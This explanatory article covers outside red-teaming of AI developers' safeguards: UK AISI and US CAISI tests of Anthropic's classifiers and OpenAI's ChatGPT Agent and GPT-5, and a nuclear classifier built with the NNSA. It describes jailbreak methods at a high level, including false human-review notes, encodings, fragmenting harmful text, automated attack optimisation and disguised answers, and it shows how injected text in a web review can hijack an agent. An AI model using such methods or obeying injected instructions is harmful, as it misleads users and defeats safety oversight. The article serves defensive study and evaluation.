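# Government and contractor red-teaming of AI developers' deployed safeguards

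## What is tested, and who tests it

Companies that offer large AI models to the public use safeguards to try to keep users from getting help with a small set of dangerous activities, chiefly making chemical and biological weapons and attacking computer systems. Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find weaknesses that can then be repaired. The name comes from military exercises in which a "red team" plays the enemy. AI developers red-team their own safeguards before a release. Since 2023 they have also let outsiders test them, namely a British and an American government institute, firms, hired specialists, prize-seekers and independent researchers. In most cases the developer agreed to the test beforehand, and often the developer also wrote the public account.

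### The layers around a model

Before a chatbot user types a request, the developer has decided who may use which abilities. Most models are open to anyone with an account, but developers reserve some abilities for people they have checked. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, restricts risky but legitimate security work such as searching for software vulnerabilities, though professionals in that field can apply for access through its Cyber Verification Program.

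The request then typically goes to an input classifier, a separate AI system that reads the user's message and estimates how likely it is to seek forbidden content. If the estimate is above a certain threshold, the service blocks the request and the main model never answers it. Requests that ask for a nerve agent by name are easy to catch. Lowering the threshold catches more disguised requests, but it also produces more false positives, such as a blocked question from a student of pesticides.

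A request that passes the classifier reaches the model, where the safeguard is trained refusal. During training, the developer rewards the model for declining such requests until declining becomes its usual response. This layer's weakness is that the same network produces both the refusal and the answer. Refusal training mostly leaves the knowledge in place, so a user who finds the right wording can still draw it out.

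An output classifier reads the model's reply as the model writes it and can stop the reply partway. It helps when a request looks innocent but the answer is dangerous, and it checks the reply however the user obtained it. Some developers classify both the user's input and the model's output, as Anthropic does with its Constitutional Classifiers. These are trained on examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content.

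After the model has answered, software and human reviewers monitor past traffic, often across many conversations. Someone who splits a dangerous question into twenty harmless-looking ones may pass every check on single messages but still stand out here. By then the user already has the answers, but the developer can identify the account and use what it learns about the method to improve the earlier layers. Anthropic reports that it updates its classifiers based on how people use its models. The developer can also ban the account, though this mostly just slows an attacker down, since a banned user may open another.

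An attacker who can keep trying is more likely to succeed. Let *p* be the chance that one attempt gets through the refusal and both classifiers, and suppose that attempts are independent. The chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is then 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* is 1 per cent, the chance of at least one success in a hundred attempts is about 63 per cent. Refusals and classifiers lower *p*, while monitoring and bans lower *n*. Skilled attackers learn from their failures, so the formula probably understates their chance of success. A tester whom the developer has exempted from bans faces a weaker system than a criminal would, which affects how to interpret the test results.

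### Jailbreaks, bypasses and retests

The field's vocabulary is easier to learn from a harmless example, such as a homework helper whose maker has set it up to give hints but never the answers.

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Suppose a homework helper is meant to withhold answers, but a pupil gets one by asking it to write a scene in which a teacher reads the answer aloud. The jailbreak is narrow if it works only for one question about the French Revolution, and universal if the same scene, with the subject swapped, also produces answers in algebra, geography and chemistry. Developers fear universal jailbreaks most because once somebody posts one online, anyone can use it for nearly any purpose.

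Bypass is a broader term for any route past a safeguard. For example, another pupil might notice that an old version of the app still connects to the helper without the hints-only rule. This is a configuration error that can be exploited without clever prompting, and training the model better would not fix it.

A developer might also keep a version of the model without its trained refusals, called a helpful-only model, and lend it to evaluators who want to measure what the model can do. After the developer fixes a weakness, the tester who found it tries the attack again. A good retest includes variations on the attack, because the fix may have blocked one particular wording without stopping the underlying method.

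### Testing a safeguard and testing a capability

Safeguard red-teamers test whether an attacker can get past a model's protections. Capability testers, often the same people, measure what the model could do for an attacker who had already got past those protections. Safeguards obstruct capability testing because a model that refuses a question about viruses scores the same as one that cannot answer it. A low score caused by refusals does not show what the model knows, so it would not predict what an attacker could get from the model after a successful jailbreak.

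For this reason developers often hand over models with their safeguards off. NIST, the US standards agency, wrote in its May 2026 announcement *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* that developers "frequently provide" its testing centre with models that have reduced or removed safeguards. Some testing can be done with safeguards on. The British institute has used questions that resemble ordinary scientific queries, which a model with safeguards will usually answer. This can work for measuring knowledge, but it is much less useful for measuring help with an obviously harmful task.

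A safeguard test needs every layer of protection switched on, as in the product customers use, whereas a capability test needs them switched off. Each test is still needed to interpret the other. A jailbreak does little harm if the model has no dangerous knowledge, and the more capable the model, the more harm a single bypass can do.

Some tests cover both capability and safeguards. In October 2026, the data and evaluation company Scale AI released DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions about processes that could make either a useful material or a harmful one. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) gives the company's results for roughly 30 models. The models were right about half the time, and the best about 67 per cent of the time. Scale's researchers had expected models to refuse more often when a question carried high risk and low benefit,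 but they found no such relation. Models answered most questions even when they had rated them as potentially dangerous. The researchers did not try to trick the models, so DualChem does not measure how they hold up under attack.

### The government institutes

Organised government testing goes back to the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the chair's statement from the summit's second day, records that ten countries, the European Union and ten companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI recognised the importance of working together to test new models before and after release. China had signed the summit's general declaration but was not among the governments named in the statement on testing. The participants did not require developers to submit models. The statement deals mainly with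 tests of "potentially harmful capabilities" and leaves developers to decide how to reduce risk, so it contains no explicit plan for governments to attack safeguards.

At the summit Britain launched its AI Safety Institute, a publicly funded body within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. According to the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report*, the department had one AI researcher in June 2023; by May 2024 the institute had more than 30 technical staff and had tested one leading model before its release. On 14 February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute, known as UK AISI. In the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, linked the new name to weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and the government said the institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech.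 Kyle also said that the institute's work would not change. That seems right for safeguard testing, since the institute already covered weapons and cyberattacks in 2024.

The American body began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Department of Commerce. MeriTalk dates the institute's first agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to August 2024. In June 2025 the Trump administration turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), the secretary complained that "censorship and regulations" had been imposed under the guise of national security, but he kept the voluntary agreements with developers and told the centre to concentrate on cyber, biological and chemical risks. CAISI later renegotiated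 its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, and in May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models.

The second renaming followed an executive order of 29 September 2026, which, as the US Department of Commerce explains, replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" throughout the executive branch. The centre is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the centre's tasks in almost the same words as the 2025 list. Testing records from 2025 and most of 2026 use the earlier name, CAISI.

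The American centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News. It has had no permanent director since the last one resigned after a few months. Two former officials told the AP that the centre's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics quoted in the report fear that political pressure could soften the centre's findings, while others expect closeness to the president to bring it more money and attention.

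Neither institute began with the legal power to demand access to a model. They test because the developer has agreed. Rozen (2026) reported in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* that the American cyber tests the Trump administration finalised in August 2026 were still voluntary.

### Firms, experts, bounty hunters and independents

Developers buy much of their outside testing from specialist firms, which build tests or carry out attacks, usually under a contract that sets what they may access and publish. Some of these firms also work with governments. Scale built DualChem with the American centre under a Cooperative Research and Development Agreement, which allows a federal laboratory to contribute staff and facilities to a private partner, but not money. Anthropic lists METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do on their own, alongside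 the two institutes among the independent bodies that have tested its models.

Contracted experts are chemists, biologists, security specialists and others whom a developer or firm hires for their knowledge. They can judge whether an answer would really help someone, which people skilled only at jailbreaking often cannot. Anthropic's safeguards team works with outside experts in this way on subjects covered by its usage rules.

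In a bug bounty, a developer publishes or sends out rules and pays hunters for each valid weakness they find, with no fee in advance. The rules give hunters permission to attack and define which attacks count. Anthropic runs its bounty programmes, including one for weaknesses in its classifiers, through HackerOne, a company that manages bug bounties for other firms.

Independent researchers have no contract with the developer. Some are funded by universities or charities, and others are unpaid. They test through ordinary accounts, under the same terms of service as other customers, or on models that anyone can download. They risk a ban and can't see the safeguards' inner workings, but no client can tell them what to leave out of their reports. Any user can report a jailbreak to Anthropic by email without prior arrangement.

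### What the British institute found in May 2024

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first technical results, *Advanced AI evaluations at AISI*, in May 2024. It tested five language models already in public use, identified only by colours, and concluded that all of them were "highly vulnerable to basic jailbreaks". The models and most of their safeguards are long obsolete, but the method is still a good introduction to how such a test works.

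The testers took harmful questions from HarmBench, a public collection, and from a private set of their own. They first asked the questions without any attack. Most models refused most of the time, although one complied with up to 28 per cent of the private questions. The testers then prepared a single jailbreak for each model, tuned it on a small group of questions and measured it on others, so that success would show a general weakness and not just a phrase that happened to work on a few questions. Each jailbreak was either a fixed template into which the tester inserted the question or a short procedure for rewriting it. A grading model, supplemented by human experts, judged whether each answer complied.

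The testers measured compliance in both the first answer and the most compliant of five. The institute showed results for four of the five models, and by the second measure all four complied with almost every question. Allowing five tries is fair, since a real attacker can also retry. The institute also used harmless questions on similar subjects to check whether the jailbreaks had made the models less accurate, because wrong instructions are less dangerous than correct ones. It saw no substantial drop in accuracy. This is indirect evidence about the harmful answers, which the testers did not score for correctness.

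The result was limited in two ways even at the time. The institute concentrated on trained refusal and listed other layers of protection as future work. The models it tested were also far less capable than today's. They solved hacking exercises written for schoolchildren, struggled with those for university students, and completed none of the software tasks that would take a person more than a few hours.

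The AI Security Institute attacked the models from outside, with the same kind of queries that any paying customer could send, and gave each developer the detailed findings for its own model. By 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI were giving its testers much more to work with. The institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* records that this included tools and details of the safeguards that neither company had made public.

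## Anthropic's classifiers, tested by the UK and US governments

The two institutes' published work with Anthropic centres on its Constitutional Classifiers, separate AI systems that check users' requests and Claude's answers. UK AISI was already attacking prototypes when Anthropic first described the method in February 2025, and by September of that year both institutes had tested several versions. Almost all public information about the results comes from Anthropic.

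### How the classifiers are made

Anthropic bases the training examples on what it calls a constitution, a list of permitted and forbidden content that its staff write in ordinary language. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) gives the example of a list that permits recipes for mustard and forbids recipes for mustard gas. Including permitted content reduces false positives, because a classifier trained only on forbidden chemistry would tend to flag all chemistry.

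The training examples come from a helpful-only model and contractors, not from Claude's users. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) explain in *Constitutional Classifiers* that the model writes questions covering every category on the list, then writes both harmful and harmless answers to them. The researchers multiply these examples by translating, paraphrasing and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. They also give the model descriptions of jailbreaking techniques and have it invent new attacks. Contractors supply more harmless requests. When a new danger appears, staff can edit the list and run the process again.

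The researchers use this material to train two language models, one as the input classifier and one as the output classifier. The input classifier also learns to block requests that try to set up a private code for the answer. After each token (a word or part of a word) that Claude writes, the output classifier estimates

p(y = 1 | t₁ … t_k),

where t₁ … t_k are the tokens so far and y is 1 if the complete answer will turn out to be harmful. The service cuts the answer off once the estimate passes a threshold. During training, the researchers penalise wrong estimates at every position, which pushes the classifier to recognise a dangerous answer early. It has to, since the user has already read whatever came before the cut.

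The first prototype refused about 44 per cent of ordinary traffic, far too much for a commercial product. A revised version raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points over Claude without classifiers, which was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations, and added 23.7 per cent to computing costs. Anthropic tested it with 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts, of which 86 per cent succeeded without the classifiers and 4.4 per cent succeeded with them. People who adapt their attacks to a particular defence are a harder test, and a public contest that month produced one universal jailbreak.

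Anthropic deployed the classifiers with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the classifiers at first covered only biological weapons, and the list of uses had gained a middle category for those that might be legitimate but are relevant to the danger. Anthropic has since published a similar four-category list for computer attacks.

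### Five kinds of weakness

Anthropic published the main account of the government tests, *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*, on 12 September 2025. CAISI and AISI tested classifiers on models including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before release, and found weaknesses both before and after the classifiers were deployed. Anthropic let them see the classifiers' scores during testing. It describes five kinds of weakness as examples, so there may have been others.

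One weakness was a form of prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text that an AI system wrongly treats as an instruction or as fact. The testers added notes falsely claiming that a human had already reviewed the material, which could get it past the classifiers entirely. These classifiers are language models that read a conversation and cannot independently check the claims in it. Anthropic says it has patched the weakness.

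The testers also developed a universal jailbreak that encoded harmful exchanges in a form the standard detection methods missed. Anthropic restructured its safeguards to deal with the whole class of weakness rather than only blocking that jailbreak.

The institutes also got harmful requests past the classifiers with simpler disguises, using ciphers and swapped characters. Anthropic improved its detection in response and says the improved systems can recognise disguised content "regardless of encoding method". This is a broad claim, since an attacker can always make up another encoding, and Anthropic published no test results to support it.

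In other universal jailbreaks, the testers broke harmful text into harmless-looking pieces and scattered them through a longer passage, using methods tailored to Anthropic's defences. Anthropic reports "targeted improvements" to its filters but does not say what they were.

The last item on the list is an automated system that the institutes built to improve an attack step by step. They used it to turn a fairly ineffective jailbreak into an effective universal one. In September 2025 Anthropic was still using the result to improve its safeguards and did not claim to have fixed the problem. With automation, each further attempt takes little effort and can start from the best attack so far. The classifier scores would have shown whether a blocked attempt came close, which helps a great deal in this kind of search. Anthropic does not say whether the automated system used them. If it did, the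 same search would be slower for an outsider who learns only that a request failed.

### Patching and redesigning

In its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), Anthropic estimated that it could often adjust its classifiers to fix a weakness within one to ten days. If an attack exposed a fundamental weakness, it expected to need new defences or a new architecture, which would take weeks to months.

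Anthropic's quick repair for a reported jailbreak is mostly retraining. Staff have a language model write many variations of the jailbreak, then train a new classifier on them. To test this, Anthropic took about 16,000 prompts from earlier red-teaming and split them by date. Training on variations of the earlier half cut the success rate of attacks in the later half from 11 per cent to 0.53 per cent. Building the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it another hour or two, though putting it into service could take days. Retraining also raised the share of harmless questions blocked in one set of advanced biology questions from 17.9 to 21.5 per cent.

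The false claims of human review look like a good fit for this method. The classifier already receives the harmful text and errs only by giving weight to a note it should ignore, so correctly labelled examples of such notes could teach it to ignore them. This is an inference, because Anthropic does not say how it made the patch.

Retraining is less useful when the classifier lacks the information it needs. For example, a pupil might ask the homework helper, which may give hints but no answers, to play a game in which each year of the French Revolution has the name of a colour. The pupil then asks which colour the Bastille fell in, and the helper replies "green". An output classifier that reads only the reply sees a colour, and training on more examples won't teach it that green means 1789. The input classifier has read the rules of the game, but it ran before the reply existed. Catching the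 answer requires reading the rules and the reply together.

Encoded exchanges pose the same difficulty for separate input and output classifiers, which would explain why Anthropic changed the structure. The company did not describe the new structure in September 2025. Four months later, its researchers published a design that classifies input and output together. They thanked UK AISI and CAISI for attacking various versions of the system, but did not say that the design was a response to the institutes' jailbreak.

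Anthropic wrote in its February 2026 risk report that it knew of no publicly available universal jailbreak of these classifiers since May 2025. It said it had fixed all but the most recent of the jailbreaks that bounty hunters and outside red-teamers had reported privately. It acknowledged that these repairs had taken longer than it had hoped, but did not say how long.

### The January 2026 version

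*Constitutional Classifiers++* by Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) presents the new design and describes two ways around the older system. One breaks a harmful request into scattered pieces and has the model reassemble it. The other has the model disguise its answer, for instance by calling chemicals food flavourings. Both resemble what the institutes had found.

The researchers replaced the input classifier with an "exchange classifier", which assesses each stretch of Claude's answer together with the conversation that led to it. It worked well enough alone that they dropped the output classifier too. Paid attackers found serious weaknesses in the new system about half as often per attempt, but they found only two, so the difference could be chance. The exchange classifier needed 50 per cent more computation than the two classifiers it replaced.

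To reduce the compute required, the researchers first put a lightweight classifier in front of a more compute-intensive one. The lightweight classifier screens everything and passes on what looks suspicious. Many false alarms are acceptable at this stage because an alarm leads to a second check rather than a refusal.

They then found something cheaper still for the first stage. While Claude writes, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, which the service would normally use once and discard. A linear probe multiplies these numbers by learned weights and adds them up:

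p = σ(w · ψ_t + b).

Here ψ_t is the activations at token t, w and b are learned in training, and σ converts the total into a probability. The researchers average the score over 16 consecutive tokens during training so that one odd word does not trigger the probe. On an open model with 27 billion parameters, they estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

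In the finished system, the probe checks all traffic and sends about 5.5 per cent of it to the stronger classifier. The final score weights the probe at 0.55 and the classifier at 0.45. The combination works better than either part because the two tend to make different mistakes. However, the researchers found that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

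Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the classifiers add roughly 1 per cent to computing, down from 23.7 per cent. In a trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic in December 2025, the system flagged 0.05 per cent of requests. Anthropic calls this an 87 per cent drop in refusals from the 0.38 per cent in the first paper. That comparison is generous, because Cunningham and colleagues measured a rate of 0.073 per cent for the system this one replaced, so most of the improvement came before the redesign. The reduction in computing is much clearer, since the new system needs about 3.5 per cent of the computing its predecessor did.

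No paid attacker found a universal jailbreak of the finished system. Expert red-teamers outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks of an intermediate version, which had the two stages but no probe, using automated tools and substantial effort. Cunningham and colleagues do not name these experts.

A successful jailbreak may still yield poor answers. Two attacks that split up requests and disguised answers cut Claude Opus 4's score on a set of graduate-level science questions from 74.2 per cent to 49 and 32.3 per cent. The researchers don't find this very reassuring, because the gap between the two results suggests to them that someone could find a third attack that lowers the score less.

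### The nuclear agency's classifier

Like the institutes, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy responsible for the country's nuclear weapons, began by testing a model, and it then helped to build a safeguard. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reported that the agency had been red-teaming Claude 3 Sonnet in a top secret environment since April 2024.

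Anthropic could not have written the list of forbidden content alone, because much of what makes a nuclear question dangerous is secret. After a year of red-teaming, the agency listed signs that distinguish worrying conversations about weapons from ordinary ones about energy, medicine or policy. It prepared the list at a classification level that let it share the contents with Anthropic, whose staff used them to build a classifier.

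The agency could not share classified material and Anthropic did not want to share its users' conversations, so they tested the classifier on invented prompts, more than 300 of them according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. Anthropic ran the prompts through the classifier, the agency checked the labels, and Anthropic made changes and repeated the process.

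Anthropic reports that the classifier caught 94.8 per cent of the prompts about nuclear weapons, raised no false alarms on the harmless ones, and labelled 96.2 per cent of all prompts correctly. If *h* is the harmful share of the prompts, then 0.948*h* + (1 − *h*) = 0.962, so *h* is about 0.73. In a set of 300, only about 80 prompts would have been harmless. A classifier that raises no false alarms on 80 harmless prompts could still have an actual false-alarm rate of nearly 4 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level. That would be a serious problem in real use, where almost every conversation is harmless.

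Anthropic saw false alarms when it ran the classifier on a portion of Claude's traffic. News from the Middle East led people to discuss nuclear weapons, and the classifier flagged some of those conversations. A further step that summarises several flagged conversations together cleared them. The classifier also caught prompts from Anthropic's own red-teamers, who did not know it was running.

The 94.8 per cent comes from a test of whether the nuclear classifier could tell dangerous subjects from harmless ones, while the roughly 95 per cent for the first Constitutional Classifiers is the share of jailbreaks they stopped. The agency told Anthropic what to look for, but Anthropic does not report that the agency tried to disguise requests from the finished classifier, as the institutes did with the classifiers they tested. How well the nuclear classifier would resist a skilled jailbreaker remains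 unknown.

### What the public does not know

Anthropic's account of the institutes' work contains no numbers. It does not say how many attacks the testers tried, how many succeeded, how long the universal jailbreaks took to find or how good the resulting answers were. It also does not say when each jailbreak was found or by which institute. Anthropic kept giving the testers newer versions, so they could have retried their old attacks, but it reports no retest results. Readers cannot tell whether a jailbreak took an afternoon or three months of expert work, which would imply very different levels of protection.

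The AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, added little detail. Each published a short notice that refers readers to the companies' posts, the American one being NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025). NIST does confirm that the work led to concrete security improvements. Davies, whose team tests most of the leading developers' safeguards, gives some further support in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI. Davies describes finding and reporting attacks on the Constitutional Classifiers and working with Anthropic to fix them. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute published its own automated technique for generating universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

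Testers who attack a classifier also learn nothing about traffic that bypasses it. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes such a gap, which Anthropic disclosed in August 2026. From May 2025 to April 2026, which includes the release of Claude Opus 4.1, the biological classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors rate Claude's answers. Anthropic's later review found no clearly concerning misuse.

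*U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (Axios, 2026) reported that Anthropic's agreement with CAISI was still in force in May 2026. By September, Anthropic's relations with UK AISI had become less close. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reported that Anthropic had declined to let the institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, and that people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times the decision had caused concern within the institute and the British government.

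## OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, tested by the UK and US governments

OpenAI published *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* on 12 September 2025, the same day that Anthropic published its own account of working with the two institutes. It describes two projects. From May to August, UK AISI acted as a malicious user and tried to get past the safeguards against helping with biological weapons. In July, CAISI looked for ways an outsider could take over ChatGPT Agent while somebody else was using it. The two institutes were therefore testing largely different defences.

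OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent on 17 July 2025. It is a mode of ChatGPT that carries out tasks by browsing websites, running code and, if the user allows it, working with the user's email and files. GPT-5, the company's next main model, followed on 7 August.

### The biological safeguards

OpenAI rates a model "High" in biology and chemistry if it could meaningfully help a novice to cause severe biological harm. ChatGPT Agent was the first release the company treated as High. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) calls the decision a precaution, because the company had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level.

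OpenAI and outside biologists worked through how somebody might try to turn a known virus into a weapon, and at which steps an AI model would help most. OpenAI concluded that such a person would have to keep questioning the model for weeks or months, and it designed the safeguards around that. It concentrated on universal jailbreaks, which are methods that work every time, because they matter more than a single leaked answer. If an attacker needs months, OpenAI also has time to notice and ban the account.

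The safeguards sort biological content into three categories. The model must refuse help that almost nobody but a weapon-maker would want. It may discuss riskier laboratory work, such as modifying organisms that reproduce themselves, only in general terms, even though vaccine researchers need the details too. It may explain basic science freely. Teran compares the categories to a traffic light in *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards*, an article for the Nuclear Threat Initiative.

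OpenAI tested ChatGPT Agent's trained refusals on prompts from red-teamers with relevant doctorates who had been trying to draw out forbidden answers. The agent responded safely to 87.9 per cent of them, compared with 77.9 per cent for o4-mini, an earlier model that OpenAI did not rate High. The other safeguard layers have to deal with the remaining 12 per cent.

Two more models check the conversation as it happens. A fast classifier detects only whether the subject is biology. If it is, a slower reasoning model classifies the reply and determines whether the user may see it. The two models cover all of the agent's traffic, including user messages, calls to outside tools and final answers. Anthropic's system of January 2026 also runs a check that takes little compute before one that takes more, but its first check detects harm, which is probably harder to recognise than a subject.

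OpenAI measured recall, the share of the target content that a system catches, and precision, the share of its alarms that are correct. The subject classifier's recall was 96.0 per cent and its precision 73.7 per cent. Low precision matters little at this stage, because a false alarm only sends the reasoning model an irrelevant conversation. The reasoning model missed about one dangerous example in six (83.8 per cent recall), and about a third of its alarms were wrong (64.7 per cent precision). These examples were deliberately hard and included jailbreaks that had beaten an earlier version of the monitor, so it probably does better on ordinary traffic.

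A miss rate of one in six also explains why universal jailbreaks are so useful to attackers. Suppose an attacker needs five dangerous answers, and the monitor misses each one with probability 0.162. If the misses were independent, the chance of all five getting through would be 0.162⁵, or about 1 in 9,000. But a universal jailbreak uses the same disguise each time, and a disguise that gets past the monitor once will probably do so again. The chance of getting all five answers could then be close to the chance of getting one.

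In addition to the monitors, automated systems and human reviewers look for accounts to ban. OpenAI may also notify the police in extreme cases. It tested the process on its own red-teamers by sending two days of their traffic to the enforcement team, which reviewed every active tester and banned the accounts. OpenAI does not say how long this took or whether any testers tried to hide.

GPT-5 used the same two monitors as ChatGPT Agent. OpenAI did not retest them for the new model, and its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) repeated the ChatGPT Agent figures. OpenAI had trained earlier models either to comply or to refuse, but it trained GPT-5 to give the most helpful answer that was still safe, which might be an explanation without the working details. On the red-teamers' prompts, GPT-5's reasoning version responded safely 92.1 per cent of the time, compared with 82.9 per cent for its predecessor,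 o3. A monitor developed around one model's replies may do less well on another's, so new evidence about the monitors had to come from people attacking the whole system.

GPT-5 was also the first model rated High that OpenAI offered through its API, the interface that other companies use to build products on its models. Bans are harder to apply there because OpenAI may see only the company's account, not the people using its product. OpenAI introduced an identifier that a company can attach to each of its users, so OpenAI can block one person without cutting off everyone else. Companies did not initially have to use it, but if OpenAI saw repeated requests for harmful biological information, it would recommend the identifier and might withdraw access from a company that declined.

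Teran praised the design but asked how well it would resist jailbreaks and how quickly OpenAI would detect attempts to bypass it. UK AISI's work partly answers the first question.

### Attack, repair and attack again

UK AISI began its attacks in May 2025, before either product was released, starting with o3 and an earlier version of the safeguards. Its team of red-teaming specialists and biosecurity experts looked for universal jailbreaks, using dangerous questions that OpenAI supplied. OpenAI also gave the team unreleased prototypes and the monitors' written reasoning, and turned off the account bans that would have interrupted an ordinary attacker.

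Over four rounds of attack and repair, the testers found seven universal attacks on o3 that also worked on early versions of ChatGPT Agent, probably because they exploited something the two systems had in common. OpenAI reported at the agent's release that it had patched all seven and would send the testers the updated system for more testing. VentureBeat attributed the attacks in places to the 16 biologists OpenAI had hired, but OpenAI lists them under government testing.

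Through both releases, the institute kept attacking prototypes and OpenAI kept strengthening them. The two teams met about once a week, and OpenAI used the institute's findings to build special configurations for the next tests. OpenAI could also switch off some layers so that the testers could work on others, because an attack that the first layer blocks gives no information about the second.

Because it tested in rounds, the institute could also attack the fixes, which a tester who delivers a single report before launch usually cannot do. OpenAI did not publish results for each round, so outsiders cannot tell how much harder the fourth round was than the first.

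By the end of the summer the institute had produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some led OpenAI to make engineering changes to the product. Others led it to correct how it enforced its policies, which suggests that the written rules were sound but the system was applying them wrongly. OpenAI gives no examples of these corrections. Where a classifier was weak, the company trained it further on the problem.

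OpenAI also used the institute's universal jailbreaks to improve its monitors and to measure the improvement. The testers found some of these jailbreaks by hand and others with automated methods. The measurement may overstate the improvement, since a monitor trained on a set of attacks will do better on that set than on new attacks. OpenAI does not say whether it kept any of the jailbreaks out of training, as Anthropic did with half of the prompts in its retraining experiment.

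OpenAI found tests of the complete product especially useful. They revealed configuration flaws that could let harmful material enter or leave without triggering moderation. The company does not identify these flaws, but the hints-only homework helper illustrates the general problem. Suppose its maker checks everything the pupil and the helper type to each other. If the helper can also save notes to an unchecked shared folder, the pupil can ask it to put the answer there until the engineers extend the check to the folder. ChatGPT Agent has a browser, a place to run code and connections to other services, so it has many more such routes than a chat window, and a tester who only sends questions to the model would not find them.

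The work was unfinished when GPT-5 came out. The institute had found several jailbreaks that overcame the model's refusals without making its answers worse. OpenAI's monitor flagged the output from most of them, but one evaded every layer of safeguards. On the day of release, OpenAI wrote that this jailbreak "is being patched". In its September account, OpenAI didn't say whether or when it had finished the patch. CAISI also had early access to GPT-5 and evaluated its safeguards, but OpenAI included none of CAISI's findings in the system card.

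### How hard the late attacks were

OpenAI defended releasing GPT-5 in this state by arguing that an ordinary user could not have built the same jailbreak unnoticed, because the attempt would have raised numerous flags and eventually led to a ban. In September it made a similar argument about the whole project. It reported that UK AISI considered the safeguards to have become substantially stronger. Towards the end, universal attacks on the full system needed sophisticated techniques and raised many flags while the testers were developing them.

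This is OpenAI's account of the AI Security Institute's opinion. The institute called the collaboration successful, so it presumably accepts the account, but it did not state the finding itself. Neither organization published the number of flags, the hours of work or the number of flags that would lead to a ban.

An outsider, who cannot read the monitors' reasoning and has an account to lose, would probably have found the work harder. These obstacles matter less once somebody has finished a jailbreak, because developing it raises flags, but using a method that evades every layer may raise few or none. A skilled group could lose many accounts building a jailbreak and then pass it to others whose accounts have no history. OpenAI expects attackers to use several accounts and takes measures against banned users who return, but it has not published how well these measures work. It also monitors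 social media for new jailbreaks and pays selected researchers to report them. This helps against jailbreaks posted publicly, but much less against one that a small group keeps to itself.

An attacker might also do some of the work where OpenAI can't see it, for instance on a model that anyone can download. Some jailbreaks that worked on o3 also worked on ChatGPT Agent, but this is weak evidence that jailbreaks transfer between different companies' models, since both systems belonged to OpenAI and used related safeguards.

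OpenAI accepts that someone may discover a new universal jailbreak after release. It considers the risk small enough because such jailbreaks are hard to find, and because it expects to ban people looking for them and fix any that become public. UK AISI's evidence supports this for an individual working alone through ordinary accounts, but it has little bearing on a patient, well-resourced group.

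OpenAI also considered a user who could gather dangerous information without a jailbreak, by asking questions that each look harmless. It judged this risk low based on an experiment with people who had no background in biology. They took two one-hour quizzes on producing dangerous biological agents, one with ordinary search tools and the other with ChatGPT Agent as well. On one subject the average score was 44.7 per cent without the agent and 50.5 per cent with it. On the other it was 37.8 per cent without the agent and 36.9 per cent with it. OpenAI designed the experiment to detect a large effect and did not find one. But its analysis of the risk was based on an attacker who questions the model for weeks or months, and an hour-long quiz is a poor test of that.

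### How an outsider can hijack an agent

The defences against biological misuse would do little in the situation CAISI tested, because OpenAI's flags and bans target the user, who in this case needs protection. The attacker may not even have an OpenAI account. But an honest user can stop an attack if the agent asks permission before an action such as sending an email. Asking permission would not prevent biological misuse, because there the user wants the dangerous answer.

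In agent hijacking, an attacker plants instructions in material that an AI agent will read, so that the agent does something harmful its user never asked for. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* attributes the weakness to how developers build agents, which generally receive the developer's instructions and outside material as a single input, without a clear separation between the two. For example, if a user asks an agent to compare hotels and a guest review contains an instruction to forward the user's emails to a stranger, the model may treat that instruction as part of the task. The technique is a form of prompt injection, like the false notes about human review that fooled Anthropic's classifiers.

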